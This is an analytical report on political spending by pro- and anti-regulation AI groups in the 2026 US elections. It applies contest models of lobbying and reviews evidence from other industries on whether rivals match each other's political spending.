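The 2026 elections supported the second prediction more than the first. Public First spent about three-quarters as much on candidates as Leading the Future did. Leading the Future's $4.8 million for Graham was the AI industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race, and she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future kept $20 million in the bank, which suggests that its managers saw few races where spending more would have been worthwhile, though they may also be saving for 2028.

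### Does the money work?

If money has little effect on policy, small budgets make sense however large the stakes. Only one in four of the studies reviewed by Ansolabehere and colleagues found that contributions buy legislators' votes, and the link nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between legislators and between the places they represent.

A few studies report enormous returns on political contributions. One cited in the same review estimated that contributions from sugar producers' PACs changed the outcome of a vote on an amendment to the 1985 farm bill. By the review's figures, the industry gained more than $5 billion over five years from $192,000 of contributions. If such returns were common, other industries would copy the sugar producers, but most firms do not contribute at all.

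Election results are a poor test of whether spending works because groups choose which races to enter. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races in 2026, according to PaidForPolitics, but donors also favour candidates who are likely to win anyway. In competitive races, a group may instead enter because its candidate is in trouble. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, but nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the money.

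The most expensive AI contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the stricter version of New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Fortune (2026) put total spending for Bores at $19 million, including money from other groups that favour safety rules. He lost to Micah Lasher, for whom no AI company had spent heavily, and Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI rules. Bores's defeat may therefore have changed little for either side.

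### Kang's study of energy lobbying

The most direct estimate of what a lobbying dollar buys comes from the energy industry. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) followed 538 policies through the 2007–2008 Congress. Each policy was a single-issue part of a bill, such as a tax credit for solar power. Kang tracked these parts because lawmakers often move them from one bill to another. The policies appeared in 445 bills, of which only five became law, but those five contained 45 of the policies.

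Energy companies and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years. Kang sorted the 42 largest players into four coalitions, for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewables, and treated them as rivals in a contest over each policy. Lobbying reports do not show how much a company spent on each policy, so Kang worked it out by assuming that a coalition spends on a policy until one more dollar would bring back exactly one dollar.

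Kang found that it would cost a coalition at least $3 million to raise or lower a policy's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points if no one else lobbied. Opposing lobbies cancelled out 20% of the direct effects of lobbying, and lobbying moved the average policy's chance by only 0.05 percentage points. Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137% and 152%, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. For a policy worth $500 million, a change of 1.2 percentage points is worth about $6 million, twice the minimum cost of $3 million.

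Companies can earn high average returns on lobbying and still spend little if the first dollars earn the most. A coalition's first meetings with a committee may be much more valuable than hiring a fifth law firm. Earlier work on universities that lobby Congress for grants assumed that a university gets nothing unless it lobbies and that universities do not compete with each other. Kang drops both assumptions and argues that each can make lobbying look more profitable than it is.

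Kang's results cannot show whether companies spend too little, though, because the method assumes that they spend the most profitable amount. Kang also left environmental groups out of the contest, which matters for a comparison with AI because the guardrails camp includes nonprofits and donors who are not defending profits. Most of the 538 policies were provisions that few voters had heard of, while the fight over preempting state AI laws is much more public.

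Suppose money worked as well on preemption as on energy policy, and preemption was worth $10 billion to the light-touch camp. Spending $3 million would then raise the chance of preemption by 1.2 percentage points, which would be worth $120 million, a return of 40 to 1. The camp should keep spending until extra influence became much more expensive. If it is already spending as much as makes sense, then either money has much less effect on AI policy than on energy policy, or the people who pay have much less than $10 billion to gain.

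### When lawmakers say no

Lawmakers may take donations and meetings without changing their votes. The Senate's vote of 99 to 1 to drop preemption from the 2025 budget bill is hard to explain if tech money was buying many senators. Voters also made it riskier for lawmakers to make concessions to AI companies. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan. OpenAI's president had helped to fund Leading the Future, but in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

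*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks of AI groups put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million in the fight over Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Resistance explains the companies' disappointing results in Congress better than it explains their dealings with the White House. Congress as a whole has granted them very little, but in December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws and lifted the ban on Nvidia's chip sales to China.

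### Fitting the model to the spending

Contest models can also be used to estimate the stakes from what the camps actually spent, assuming they spent rationally. In the basic two-player model with r = 1, each player's share of the spending matches its share of the stakes. If the light-touch camp spent $36.0 million in total and the guardrails camp spent $26.8 million, a win would be worth about $147 million to the light-touch camp and $110 million to the guardrails camp.

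Those stakes look far too small. A stake of $10 billion would be only 2% of OpenAI's value in October 2025, and other companies would gain too. An opponent with a small stake could explain the low total, since total spending in the model never exceeds the smaller stake, but it doesn't explain how much each camp spent. With stakes of $10 billion and $100 million, the model predicts $99 million in total, not far from what the camps spent. But it also predicts that the light-touch camp would supply 99% of the money, and that camp supplied only 57%.

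So suppose instead that the stakes are equal, at V = $10 billion. The model with r = 1 then predicts that each camp spends V/4, or $2.5 billion. Each camp actually spent something closer to $50 million, counting its election money and part of its supporters' lobbying. Since spending per player is rV/4, the model fits if

r = 4 × $50 million / $10 billion = 0.02

At r = 0.02, spending hardly affects who wins. A camp that outspends its rival by ten to one has a 51.2% chance of winning, and one that outspends it by a hundred to one has a 52.3% chance. But Tullock's formula gives odd results when a camp spends little or nothing. Against a rival that spends $50 million, a camp that spends nothing is certain to lose, while a camp that spends $1 has a 41% chance of winning. In real politics, a camp with voters on its side can win without spending anything.

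A more realistic model lets each side start with some influence. Write B for the influence already in place, measured in dollars and split equally between the camps. It stands for everything other than the new money that affects the outcome, including voters' opinions, party loyalties and old relationships in Congress. If one camp spends x and the other spends y, the first camp's chance of winning is

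p = (B/2 + x) / (B + x + y)

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V(B/2 + y) / (B + x + y)². A camp stops spending when this equals 1. The camps are alike, so x = y, and the condition becomes V / (2(B + 2x)) = 1. This gives

x = V/4 − B/2

If the stakes (V) are $10 billion and each camp spends $50 million (x), existing influence (B) must be worth $4.9 billion. Each camp's spending is then tiny next to the influence it already has, which seems reasonable. But with these values, small changes in the stakes cause very large changes in spending.

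| Stake, V | Spending per camp if r = 0.02 | Spending per camp if B = $4.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $9.8 billion | $49 million | nothing |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10.5 billion | $52.5 million | $175 million |
| $11 billion | $55 million | $300 million |

In the model with background influence, a 10% rise in the stakes multiplies spending by six, and a 2% fall reduces it to zero. Nobody can estimate the value of preemption to within 10%, so the model cannot predict how much the camps will spend. Adjusting B after the fact can make the model fit any budget.

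The fit also depends on a coincidence, because B would have to be just under half of V separately in every industry that spends a little on politics. Defence firms, sugar producers and AI companies have very different stakes, and there is no reason why the existing influence in each industry should be just under half of what is at stake there. A background term explains more naturally why 40% of the Fortune 500 had no PAC. It also suggests that budgets can jump when a company's stakes cross a threshold. Anthropic's lobbying rose nearly fifteenfold from 2023 to 2025, but the company's value also grew many times over, so a model in which spending rises in line with the stakes could also fit.

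The two camps can start with unequal background influence, and a camp that voters already favour needs to spend less. In this model, each camp spends only until its background influence and the influence it buys add up to V/4. If public support alone gives the guardrails camp more than that, it spends nothing, and further support for it makes the light-touch camp spend less too. Suppose both camps start out spending $50 million and the light-touch camp's background influence stays at $2.45 billion. The light-touch camp then does best to spend nothing once the guardrails camp's background influence reaches about $3.3 billion. This may partly explain why both camps spent less after the primaries, as opposition to data centres grew. In the general-election races called by mid-November, PaidForPolitics counted only $6.8 million from the light-touch camp and $1.1 million from the guardrails camp.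 Money may also matter less in general elections, when most people vote for a party.

However the model is adjusted, if V is $10 billion, an extra $3 million raises the chance of winning by only 0.03 percentage points, a fortieth of what Kang estimated for energy policy. Money may well matter less in a fight that voters are watching, but publicity alone seems unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. At Kang's rate, $3 million breaks even for a player with $250 million at stake, which is much closer to the stakes implied by the camps' actual spending. The donors may have had about that much to gain. Each company would get only part of the industry's gain from winning, which also gives it a reason to let others pay.

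## In theory, when does one side's spending make a rival spend more?

The equilibrium formulas give the amounts two rivals end up spending, but how one reacts when the other raises its budget depends on its best response, the most profitable amount to spend against each amount the other might spend. In Tullock's contest, a player that is ahead does best to answer a rival's increase by spending more, while a player that is behind does best to spend less.

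### The best-response curve

At r = 1, a player with a stake of V that spends x against a rival's X expects a profit of

V × x / (x + X) − x

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by VX / (x + X)². The player stops where this equals 1, so (x + X)² = VX, which gives

x = √(VX) − X

Suppose a taxi licence is worth 400 to a firm. The table shows its best response at r = 1 and in a more decisive contest with r = 2.

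| Rival spends | Best response, r = 1 | Chance of winning, r = 1 | Best response, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 75% | 74 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 161 |
| 225 | 75 | 25% | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When r = 1 and the rival spends 25, the firm's best response is to spend 75. If the rival raises its spending to 100, one more dollar from the firm would return $1.31, so the firm also raises its spending to 100. If the rival then spends 225, the last dollar of the firm's 100 returns only $0.85, so the firm cuts back to 75. The firm's best response peaks where the rival spends V/4 (here 100), which is also where the two spend the same amount, and falls to zero where the rival spends V. If the rival spends nothing, the firm has no best response, because any tiny sum would win and half of it would win too, as *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex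 Costs* (2024) points out.

The slope of the curve gives the strength of the reaction. For each extra dollar from the rival, the best response changes by

(x − X) / 2X

When its rival spends another dollar, a firm that spends three times as much as the rival adds a dollar, but a firm that spends 20% more than the rival adds only 10 cents. If the light-touch camp's $36.0 million and the guardrails camp's $26.8 million of election spending were best responses at r = 1, another dollar from the guardrails camp would have led the light-touch camp to spend about 17 cents more. Another dollar from the light-touch camp would have led the guardrails camp to spend about 13 cents less.

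When r is above 1, a player also has to check whether it would do better to spend nothing. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) includes this condition in the best response. At r = 2, the firm outspends its rival whenever the rival spends less than 200. If the rival spends exactly 200, the firm matches it, paying 200 for an even chance at 400, and expects no profit. If the rival spends any more, the firm drops out. In a contest that the highest spender always wins, the firm spends slightly more than its rival at every level below 400. The more decisive the contest, the more strongly a firm responds to its rival's spending and the more suddenly it drops out.

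Low decisiveness has the opposite effect. For any r up to 1, a 1% rise in the rival's spending changes a player's best response by

r(2p − 1) / (1 + r(2p − 1)) percent

where p is the player's own chance of winning. At r = 0.02, the value that fits the AI camps' small budgets, even a camp that was almost certain to win would answer a 10% rise in its rival's spending with a rise of at most 0.2%.

The model with background influence also predicts almost no matching. With stakes of $10 billion, two camps that spend $50 million each are exactly at the peak of the best-reply curve. If one tripled its spending to $150 million, the other's best reply would be to cut its own by about $1 million. So if the AI camps did match each other closely, the models that best fit their small budgets would have failed a second test. The matching would need another explanation, such as individual races that money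 can swing more easily, or donors who learn from a rival's spending that the rival has more at stake than they thought.

### The favourite answers and the underdog retreats

Rivals with unequal stakes settle on opposite sides of the peak in their best-response curves. If the licence is worth 300 to a firm that already owns a fleet and 100 to its rival, they spend 56.25 and 18.75 at r = 1. If the underdog then adds a dollar, the favourite's best reply is to add about a dollar too, but if the favourite adds a dollar, the underdog's best reply is to cut about 33 cents. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) describes a broad family of contests, extending well beyond Tullock's formula, in which a player's best response rises with its rival's spending while the player is ahead, peaks when the two are level, and falls once the player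 is behind.

Near equilibrium, then, the two sides cannot both be matching each other's increases, but both can still spend more at the same time. If a new bill doubles both firms' stakes, to 600 and 200, both double their spending because of the bill. On a chart, the two budgets would rise together, just as they would if each firm were responding to the other's spending.

When both rivals start far below equilibrium, each one's spending makes the other spend more. Suppose the licence is worth 400 to each of two firms, and each begins by spending 25. Each does better by raising its spending to 75 in response to the other's 25, then to 98, and after one more round both are within a few cents of 100. They stop there, at a quarter of the licence's value (V/4), even without a truce. A new industry's first years in politics could look like this.

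### Who moves first

So far both players have chosen without knowing what the other would do. If one can spend first, publicly and irreversibly, it can choose the amount that serves it best given how the other will respond. Economists call this commitment. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite that commits first spends more than it would if both moved at once, and an underdog that commits first spends less.

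The taxi firms show why. If the leader spends x, the follower's best response brings the total to √(V₂x), where V₂ is the follower's stake. The leader's expected profit is then V₁√(x/V₂) − x, which is highest at

x = V₁² / 4V₂

For the fleet owner this comes to 225, but the rival gives up at 100, so the fleet owner spends 100 and wins unopposed. For the underdog it comes to 8.33, a small sum that avoids provoking the favourite into spending more.

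| Who moves first | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Total | Favourite's expected profit | Underdog's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.25 | 18.75 | 75 | 168.75 | 6.25 |
| The favourite | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| The underdog | 41.67 | 8.33 | 50 | 208.33 | 8.33 |

Both firms do best when the underdog commits to its spending first. Baik and Shogren (2008), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, first published in 1992 as a comment on Dixit's article, point out that the favourite's commitment raises the social cost of a contest while the underdog's lowers it. Wolfgang Leininger showed in 1993 that players who choose both how much to spend and whether to spend early or late agree on the order with the lower social cost. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* summarises his result: the weaker player goes first, and the two spend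 less than if they had moved together.

If an underdog wants only profit, opening with a big public campaign is therefore a mistake. An underdog that does so may have other aims, or may not think it is the underdog.

When two players have equal stakes, each spends V/4 whether they move together or in turn, so timing makes no difference. *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) proved that commitment cannot raise a player's profit in such a contest, but that it can when there are more than two players. With three equal players at r = 1, each faces rivals who together spend four-ninths of the prize. That is above V/4, the point past which a player responds to more rival spending by spending less, so an early mover can discourage later movers by spending more.

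*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) analyses contests in which any number of equal players move in any order. Early players spend more than later ones and earn more. Total spending also rises with each disclosure of what earlier players have spent, because the early players' extra spending outweighs what the later ones save. Three players who move at once spend 67% of the prize, and three who move one after another spend 79%. Five in sequence spend 96%, the same share as 24 players moving at once. This matters most for a prize such as a limited number of licences. In a fight between two camps, companies that join the same side later are allies of the first movers, so the first movers have nobody to discourage.

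Committing to spend first affects a rival's spending only if the rival observes the commitment. Morgan and Várdy show that even a small cost of observing the leader's spending eliminates the advantage of moving first. The follower can work out what a rational leader would spend, so it has no reason to check. Knowing this, the leader spends what it would have in a simultaneous contest. But the proof assumes that the follower knows the leader's stake, and neither AI camp knows the other's, so each has a reason to read the other's filings. Super PACs can commit in this way because their large outlays soon become public, while nonprofits mostly cannot.

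### Followers in the laboratory

People in experiments match rivals' spending more than the theory predicts. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) found that favourites who moved first overspent, as Dixit predicted, and that underdogs often chose the best response. But *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking* (Weimann, Yang and Vogt, 2000) found that the player who moved second had the advantage.

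Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) tested Hinnosaar's predictions most directly, in *Contests with sequential moves*. In their experiment, 333 students competed in groups of three, 25 times, for a prize of 240 points at r = 1, in one of four orders of play.

| Order of moves | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 160 | 255 |
| One, then two | 180 | 231 |
| Two, then one | 180 | 220 |
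| One by one | 189 | 206 |

Spending fell as the game became more sequential, although the theory predicts a rise. The prediction depends on first movers spending heavily and later movers spending little in response, but neither did. In the one-by-one game, the last player should have spent 40 points after seeing the others' bids, but spent 80 on average. Over time, the first movers learned that a high opening bid would not deter later players, and they bid less.

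These players had equal stakes, could win only a few dollars, and faced strangers. Their behaviour still suggests that the theory's least reliable prediction is that rivals will retreat from a large opening bid. If political donors behave the same way, a camp that spends early to discourage its opponents may find them spending as much as it does.

### War chests

In Tullock's formula, only money spent affects the chance of winning. Cash in reserve, such as the $20 million that Leading the Future had left after the 2026 elections, matters only if it changes what others do.

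A threat to spend is credible only if spending would still be worthwhile after the rival ignored the threat. A company that announces a political budget can easily change its mind. Donors to a super PAC have already given their money, and the committee's managers have less reason than a company to save it. If the managers value an unspent dollar at only 50 cents, because they can use it only in a later election, their best response is √(VX/0.5) − X, the same as if their stake had doubled.

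A war chest lowers the other side's spending when the stronger side holds it, and raises it when the weaker side holds it and becomes a closer competitor. If the fleet owner holds it, its stake of 300 works like 600, and the rival cuts its spending from 18.75 to 12.24. If the rival holds it, its stake of 100 works like 200, and the fleet owner raises its spending from 56.25 to 72.

Companies and campaigns also make threats by promising in public to win. Fu, Gürtler and Münster (2013), in *Communication and commitment in contests*, model such a promise as one that harms its maker only if it loses, by adding embarrassment to the defeat. The prospect of embarrassment raises its stake. If the fleet owner would suffer a loss of 100 in reputation, its boast makes the rival cut spending from 18.75 to 16. But the fleet owner's own expected profit falls from 168.75 to 156, because it must spend more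 and may still be embarrassed. Fu and colleagues prove that boasting is never profitable when the players know each other's stakes and can enter for free.

The boast can benefit the fleet owner if entering the contest has a fixed cost, such as setting up a committee and hiring staff. The rival expects to earn 6.25 before that cost without the boast, but only 4 with it. If the fixed cost is 5, the boast keeps the rival out and the fleet owner gets the licence unopposed. Once the rival has opened an office and raised money, it has already paid the fixed cost, so the boast can only have its weaker effect on the rival's spending.

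Boasting can also help a player whose strength is private. A strong player may announce its confidence because it is unlikely to lose and be embarrassed. If rivals already suspect that a player is strong, it may make the same announcement as a bluff even when it is weak. Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2022), in *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, study a newcomer who can spend resources to display its talent before facing an incumbent. Only an exceptionally strong newcomer does so, and the incumbent also benefits because it stops wasting effort on a contest it would lose. A display of strength has a different effect on a rival that is also strong. Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, finds that an organiser who wants the most effort should reveal the players' strengths to each other when both are strong, and otherwise reveal nothing.

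An announced sum should therefore deter a rival that is weak or has not yet entered, and provoke one that is about as strong. Rivals can only partly check the sum against filings. Leading the Future's opponents could see that its super PAC had raised far less than the group's announced total, but not how much its nonprofit arm held.

An interest group may aim its threat at candidates instead of the other camp. In the model in Chamon and Kaplan's *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), a group offers a candidate money for her support and threatens to fund her opponent if she refuses. A $2,000 gift plus a $10,000 threat has the same effect on her as a $12,000 gift, but only the $2,000 appears in the records. The theory predicts that such groups give mainly to candidates who are sure to win and rarely give to both sides of a race. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns among nonpartisan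 PACs in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's general-election money also went mostly to safe seats.

Their model has one interest group. If a second group credibly promised to spend $10,000 defending the same candidate, it would cancel much of the first group's threat without spending anything. The two groups could then match each other's reserves while their spending stayed flat, so the matching might show up in their cash on hand but not in their spending.

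### Repeated battles

AI companies and their opponents compete repeatedly, in primaries, state legislatures and Congress. The result of one contest changes what each side can gain from the next.

Suppose two equal firms compete for a licence worth 100 in a best-of-three series, with r = 1 in every round. Each spends 16.4 in the first round. If the leader wins the second round, it gets the licence. If it loses, it faces an even third round with an expected profit of 25. Winning the second round is therefore worth an extra 75 to the leader. For the trailing firm, winning only secures a place in the third round, which is worth 25. The leader spends 14.1 and the trailing firm 4.7. If the trailing firm wins, each spends 25 in the third round. Combined spending drops from 33 in the first round to 19 in the second, then rises to 50 if there is a third.

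Economists call the drop the discouragement effect. The trailing side sees little hope of winning, and the leader can spend less. The effect helps explain why an early win in New Hampshire has mattered so much in presidential primaries. Over the whole series, the firms together spend an average of 64, more than the 50 they would spend on a single round but well short of the whole prize.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) find in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that adding rounds does not necessarily close that gap. They study two equal players who fight a series of battles for one prize. In a best-of-many series, or a tug-of-war that ends when one player is a set number of wins ahead, total spending stays below a fixed share of the prize however long the contest becomes. Only the number of wins matters in these contests, not their order, so an early win never stops counting.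 A large lead becomes almost impossible to overturn, and the trailing player gives up long before the end.

The order of wins matters if the prize goes to the first player to win a set number of battles in a row, since one loss wipes out the leader's streak. Spending is 68% of the prize when the required streak is two, and it approaches the full value of the prize as the required streak gets longer. Deng and colleagues prove that players spend almost the whole prize if and only if leads are temporary, meaning that each player almost certainly reaches a point before the contest ends at which it expects to gain next to nothing.

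In their main example, an incumbent and a challenger compete over many rounds, and whoever holds the position after the last round takes the prize. In each round, an outside shock may reopen the fight. The incumbent then has a large advantage, since it might need to win only one battle to keep its position, while the challenger must win several before the incumbent wins one. But with enough rounds, the incumbent will almost certainly lose its position at some point. The challenger therefore keeps trying, the incumbent keeps defending, and together they spend nearly the full value of the prize.

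Federal AI policy looks more like this than like a best-of-three series. A later president can withdraw Trump's order against state AI laws, and the 2026 midterms reopened the question of preemption while the light-touch camp had the White House on its side. State laws are probably more durable, so a camp that has lost in many states may well give up on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the model awards one prize at the end, while a company profits from lenient rules every year they last. The model also spreads spending over the whole contest, so the camps could spend little in one election and still eventually spend most of what is at stake.

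A camp that faces different opponents in turn must also consider its reputation. Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2025), in *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, find that a strong challenger gains by looking weak to a strong opponent, and a weak challenger gains by looking strong to a weak opponent. A group's spending in an early race may therefore be a poor guide to how much it has in reserve.

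### Conditions for matching

The models imply that matching should follow these patterns, and spending records could contradict any of them.

- The side that is ahead does the matching. If groups that are losing a race regularly add money after the leader does, they are not behaving like the underdogs in the model.
- Matching between groups with similar budgets is weak. At r = 1, a group adds less than a dollar for each dollar from its rival unless it is outspending that rival by more than three to one. Dollar-for-dollar matching at near parity would mean that contests are much more decisive than r = 1, or that the groups want something besides profit.
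- The reply comes after the rival's money becomes visible. Super PAC outlays should draw replies within days, and undisclosed nonprofit spending should draw none. If replies to both are equally quick, something else is moving the two budgets.
- A group spends more where its rival has spent than in similar races that its rival ignored. If it spends the same in both, then a shared cause, such as a new bill or a close poll, explains why the budgets rise together.
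- In a linked series of battles, spending by both sides falls when one side pulls ahead and recovers when they draw level. If both sides spend more after a run of one-sided results, the discouragement effect is absent.

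## Have rivals in other industries matched each other's political spending?

Studies of other industries give better evidence that opponents' lobbying hurts a group than that the group spends more in response. Disclosure reports rarely show what two opposing sides spent on the same decision, so most researchers have counted lobbyists' contacts, legal briefs or victories instead of dollars. They also struggle to tell whether a group is responding to its rival or to the same news as its rival.

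### Lobbying friends to keep them

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, proposed that groups do this to counter their opponents' lobbying. In their account, a group has no reason to lobby a friendly senator until an opponent does, at which point it must respond or risk losing the vote.

Austen-Smith and Wright proposed that interest groups lobby friendly legislators mainly to counter lobbying by opposing groups. They tested this on the Senate's 1987 fight over President Reagan's nomination of Robert Bork, a conservative judge, to the Supreme Court, using data on which groups had lobbied which senators. As the theory predicts, groups lobbied friendly senators mainly where opposing groups had lobbied them too. Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech objected in 1996 that one exceptionally public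 fight could not support a general theory. Austen-Smith and Wright defended their work the same year in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying*.

A senator whose vote is in doubt attracts lobbyists from both sides, so finding both in one office does not show that one came because of the other. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offer an explanation of lobbying that does not depend on an opponent. They argue that lobbyists supply friendly legislators with research and labour so that those legislators can do more for a cause they already support.

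Austen-Smith and Wright's measure of opposition is also weak because it counts opposing groups. Hojnacki (2004), in *The Structure of Opposition in Public Policy Debate*, points out that such counts are a poor guide to conflict. About 25 organisations took part in the US debate on abortion, while tax cuts and managed care reform each attracted more than twice as many.

Most issues attract few lobbying groups. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (2001), Baumgartner and Leech randomly sampled 137 issues from more than 19,000 lobbying reports. The median issue involved 15 groups, and eight issues involved more than 300. The busiest 5% of issues accounted for over 45% of the lobbying, and the quietest half for less than 3%. Counteractive lobbying could therefore be common on a few high-profile issues and rare on the rest.

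Outside groups can file amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs to support one side of a Supreme Court case. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Solowiej and Collins, 2009) examined these briefs from 1953 to 2001 and found strong support for the theory that groups file to neutralise their opponents. The study covers nearly half a century of cases, which addresses the complaint about relying on Bork. But groups on both sides have a reason to file in an important case whatever their opponents do, and a brief costs far less than an election campaign.

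According to Rao's *Perspectives on Firm Strategies in the Non-Market Environment*, taxi firms and Uber lobbied different types of legislators when they fought over Toronto's ride-hailing rules. Each side seems to have looked for its own supporters instead of trying to win over the other's, though this is only one dispute in one city.

### Competitors who want the same thing

Companies that compete for customers are often allies in politics. Hersch and McDougall (2000), in *Determinants of Automobile PAC Contributions to House Incumbents*, studied donations by the political action committees of the Big Three US car makers and of dealers in Japanese cars. For each member of the House, they compared a company's donations with how many people the company and its rivals employed in the member's district. A car maker does not move a factory to answer a rival's donation, so any link must run from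 jobs to donations.

Hersch and McDougall found that each of the Big Three automakers gave more to members of Congress whose districts had its own workers, and also to those whose districts had the other two companies' workers. They found no sign that a company cut back and left the giving to a rival with more at stake. The companies may have been matching each other, but they could also have had similar reasons to give. A member with a General Motors plant in the district was probably a good ally for Ford too, on imports for example, so Ford could have given without knowing what General Motors gave.

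The dealers' interests conflicted with Detroit's. The dealers gave more to members whose districts had Japanese-owned plants and less to members whose districts had Big Three workers. An underdog in the models similarly avoids places where its rival is strong, but donors would also give this way if they simply favored politicians who already liked them. The study measures rivals' jobs but not their spending, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

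A study of the tobacco industry comes closer to a direct test. In *Interacting Corporate Political Activities with Evidence from the Tobacco Industry*, Rao and Schaufele (2021) tracked donations by two of the largest US manufacturers to individual candidates from 1992 to 2008, while control over tobacco was moving from the states towards the federal Food and Drug Administration. They modelled the donations as a game in which each company takes the other's choices into account, and concluded that the companies coordinated their giving.

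Two companies that share an enemy may coordinate by dividing up the candidates or backing the same ones, and neither pattern means that one is trying to outspend the other. The estimate assumes that each company knew what the other stood to gain from every candidate. With only two companies, researchers cannot check whether that assumption produced the result.

### The damage an opponent does

A group has a reason to respond to its opponents' lobbying only if that lobbying hurts it. Kang's estimate that opponents cancel 20% of lobbying's direct effect is evidence that it does. Egerod and Junk (2022), in *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process*, looked for the same effect in three settings.

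The first covers 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Egerod and Junk sorted the groups active on each issue into a camp for change and a camp against it, and recorded which camp got its way. They then used a spatial model, which geographers use to study how places affect their neighbours, and treated opposing camps as neighbours. A 25% increase in a camp's relative size was associated with a rise of 16 percentage points in its chance of success and a fall of about 9.5 points in its opponent's. Camps with more types of group also did better, at their opponents' expense.

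These figures are rough. On every issue one camp wins and the other loses, so a 16-point gain for one should mean a 16-point loss for the other. The model treats the camps as separate observations and does not impose this constraint. The strong negative link between the camps' results also arises partly because one camp's win is always the other's loss. The data are observational, and a popular cause may attract more groups but win without their help.

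In the second setting, 1,783 US lobbying firms competed for clients. When one firm earned more, others that shared its clients earned slightly less. The third setting covers companies in 19 jurisdictions that sought antidumping duties, which are tariffs on imports that officials judge to be unfairly cheap. Among makers of the same product, one company's success went with slightly less protection for the others. Across all products, it went with more protection for the others, probably because a ruling for one steel maker, for example, sets a precedent that helps the next.

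The evidence from the three settings does not show whether anyone raised its spending in reply. Egerod and Junk's reasoning, which follows the economist Gary Becker, suggests that the damage should be largest where opponents cannot reply. If both camps can add pressure quickly, their relative strength hardly changes, but a camp that has run out of money or members falls behind. Large damage in the first setting is therefore weak evidence against close matching, at least in the short run.

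### Fighting over a merger

Mergers make rivals' responses easier to observe because the threat has a known date. In *Acquisitions' Competitive Threat and Antitrust Lobbying by Targets' Rivals*, Testoni, Zhang and Shi (2024) studied 1,372 acquisitions that US public companies announced between 2008 and 2020. For each one, they checked whether any of the target's five closest competitors lobbied the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department in the following two years. At least one did in 214 cases.

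In 2018, for example, the biotechnology company Illumina announced a plan to buy Pacific Biosciences. Thermo Fisher, the main competitor of Pacific Biosciences, then lobbied the antitrust authorities. The Federal Trade Commission challenged the deal in 2019, the companies abandoned it, and Thermo Fisher stopped lobbying on it. Across the sample, competitors increased their antitrust lobbying after a deal became public, especially when the merging companies competed directly with each other.

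A deal was 20.5 percentage points less likely to go through when one such competitor lobbied than when none did. Completed deals took about 23 days longer, compared with an average of 137 days. When the buyer lobbied too, the drop in the likelihood of completion associated with competitors' lobbying shrank from 20.4 percentage points to 6.7. Buyers that faced hostile lobbying therefore had good reason to lobby themselves, although buyers lobbied in only 19% of deals.

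The researchers did not test whether buyers lobbied because their opponents had. They also counted all lobbying of the two agencies, and a large company may lobby them every year on unrelated matters. Competitors may prefer to attack deals that already look illegal, so some of those deals might have failed without their opposition. The study shows that companies respond politically to a rival's business move, but whether they respond the same way to a rival's political spending remains an open question.

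### One event can move every budget

The merger study has a clear starting date, but in most fights the event that prompts one company to spend also prompts its rivals, as the new bill did for the taxi firms. How closely this can imitate matching is easy to calculate. Suppose two firms ignore each other completely, and each firm's yearly change in spending is the sum of a common part, caused by events in Congress, and a private part. If the private parts are unrelated, then

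correlation between the two firms' spending = share of the variation that comes from the common part

If activity in Congress accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two rivals' political budgets, and the remaining variation is unrelated, the correlation between the budgets is 0.8. A chart of the two would look like an arms race even if neither company were responding to the other.

Rivals that respond to the same change in law can seem to be matching each other's lobbying. The yearly limit on H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for fiscal year 2004 when a temporary increase expired. The share of firms that lobbied on immigration doubled from 6% to 12% between 2003 and 2004, according to a VoxEU column that summarises the research. Two software companies that both took up the issue that year may have been responding to the lower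 limit rather than to each other.

Foreign competition has had a similar effect. In *Lobbying Behind the Frontier*, Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi (2021) compared US industries with different exposure to Chinese imports and estimated that the average increase in imports between 1999 and 2017 raised lobbying by about 31%. The extra lobbying came mainly from companies that were below average in sales, employment or research spending. Steel makers' federal lobbying rose from $4.8 million in 2000 to $12.18 million in 2018 while their output stayed roughly constant, an increase that could have happened without steel makers reacting to one another.

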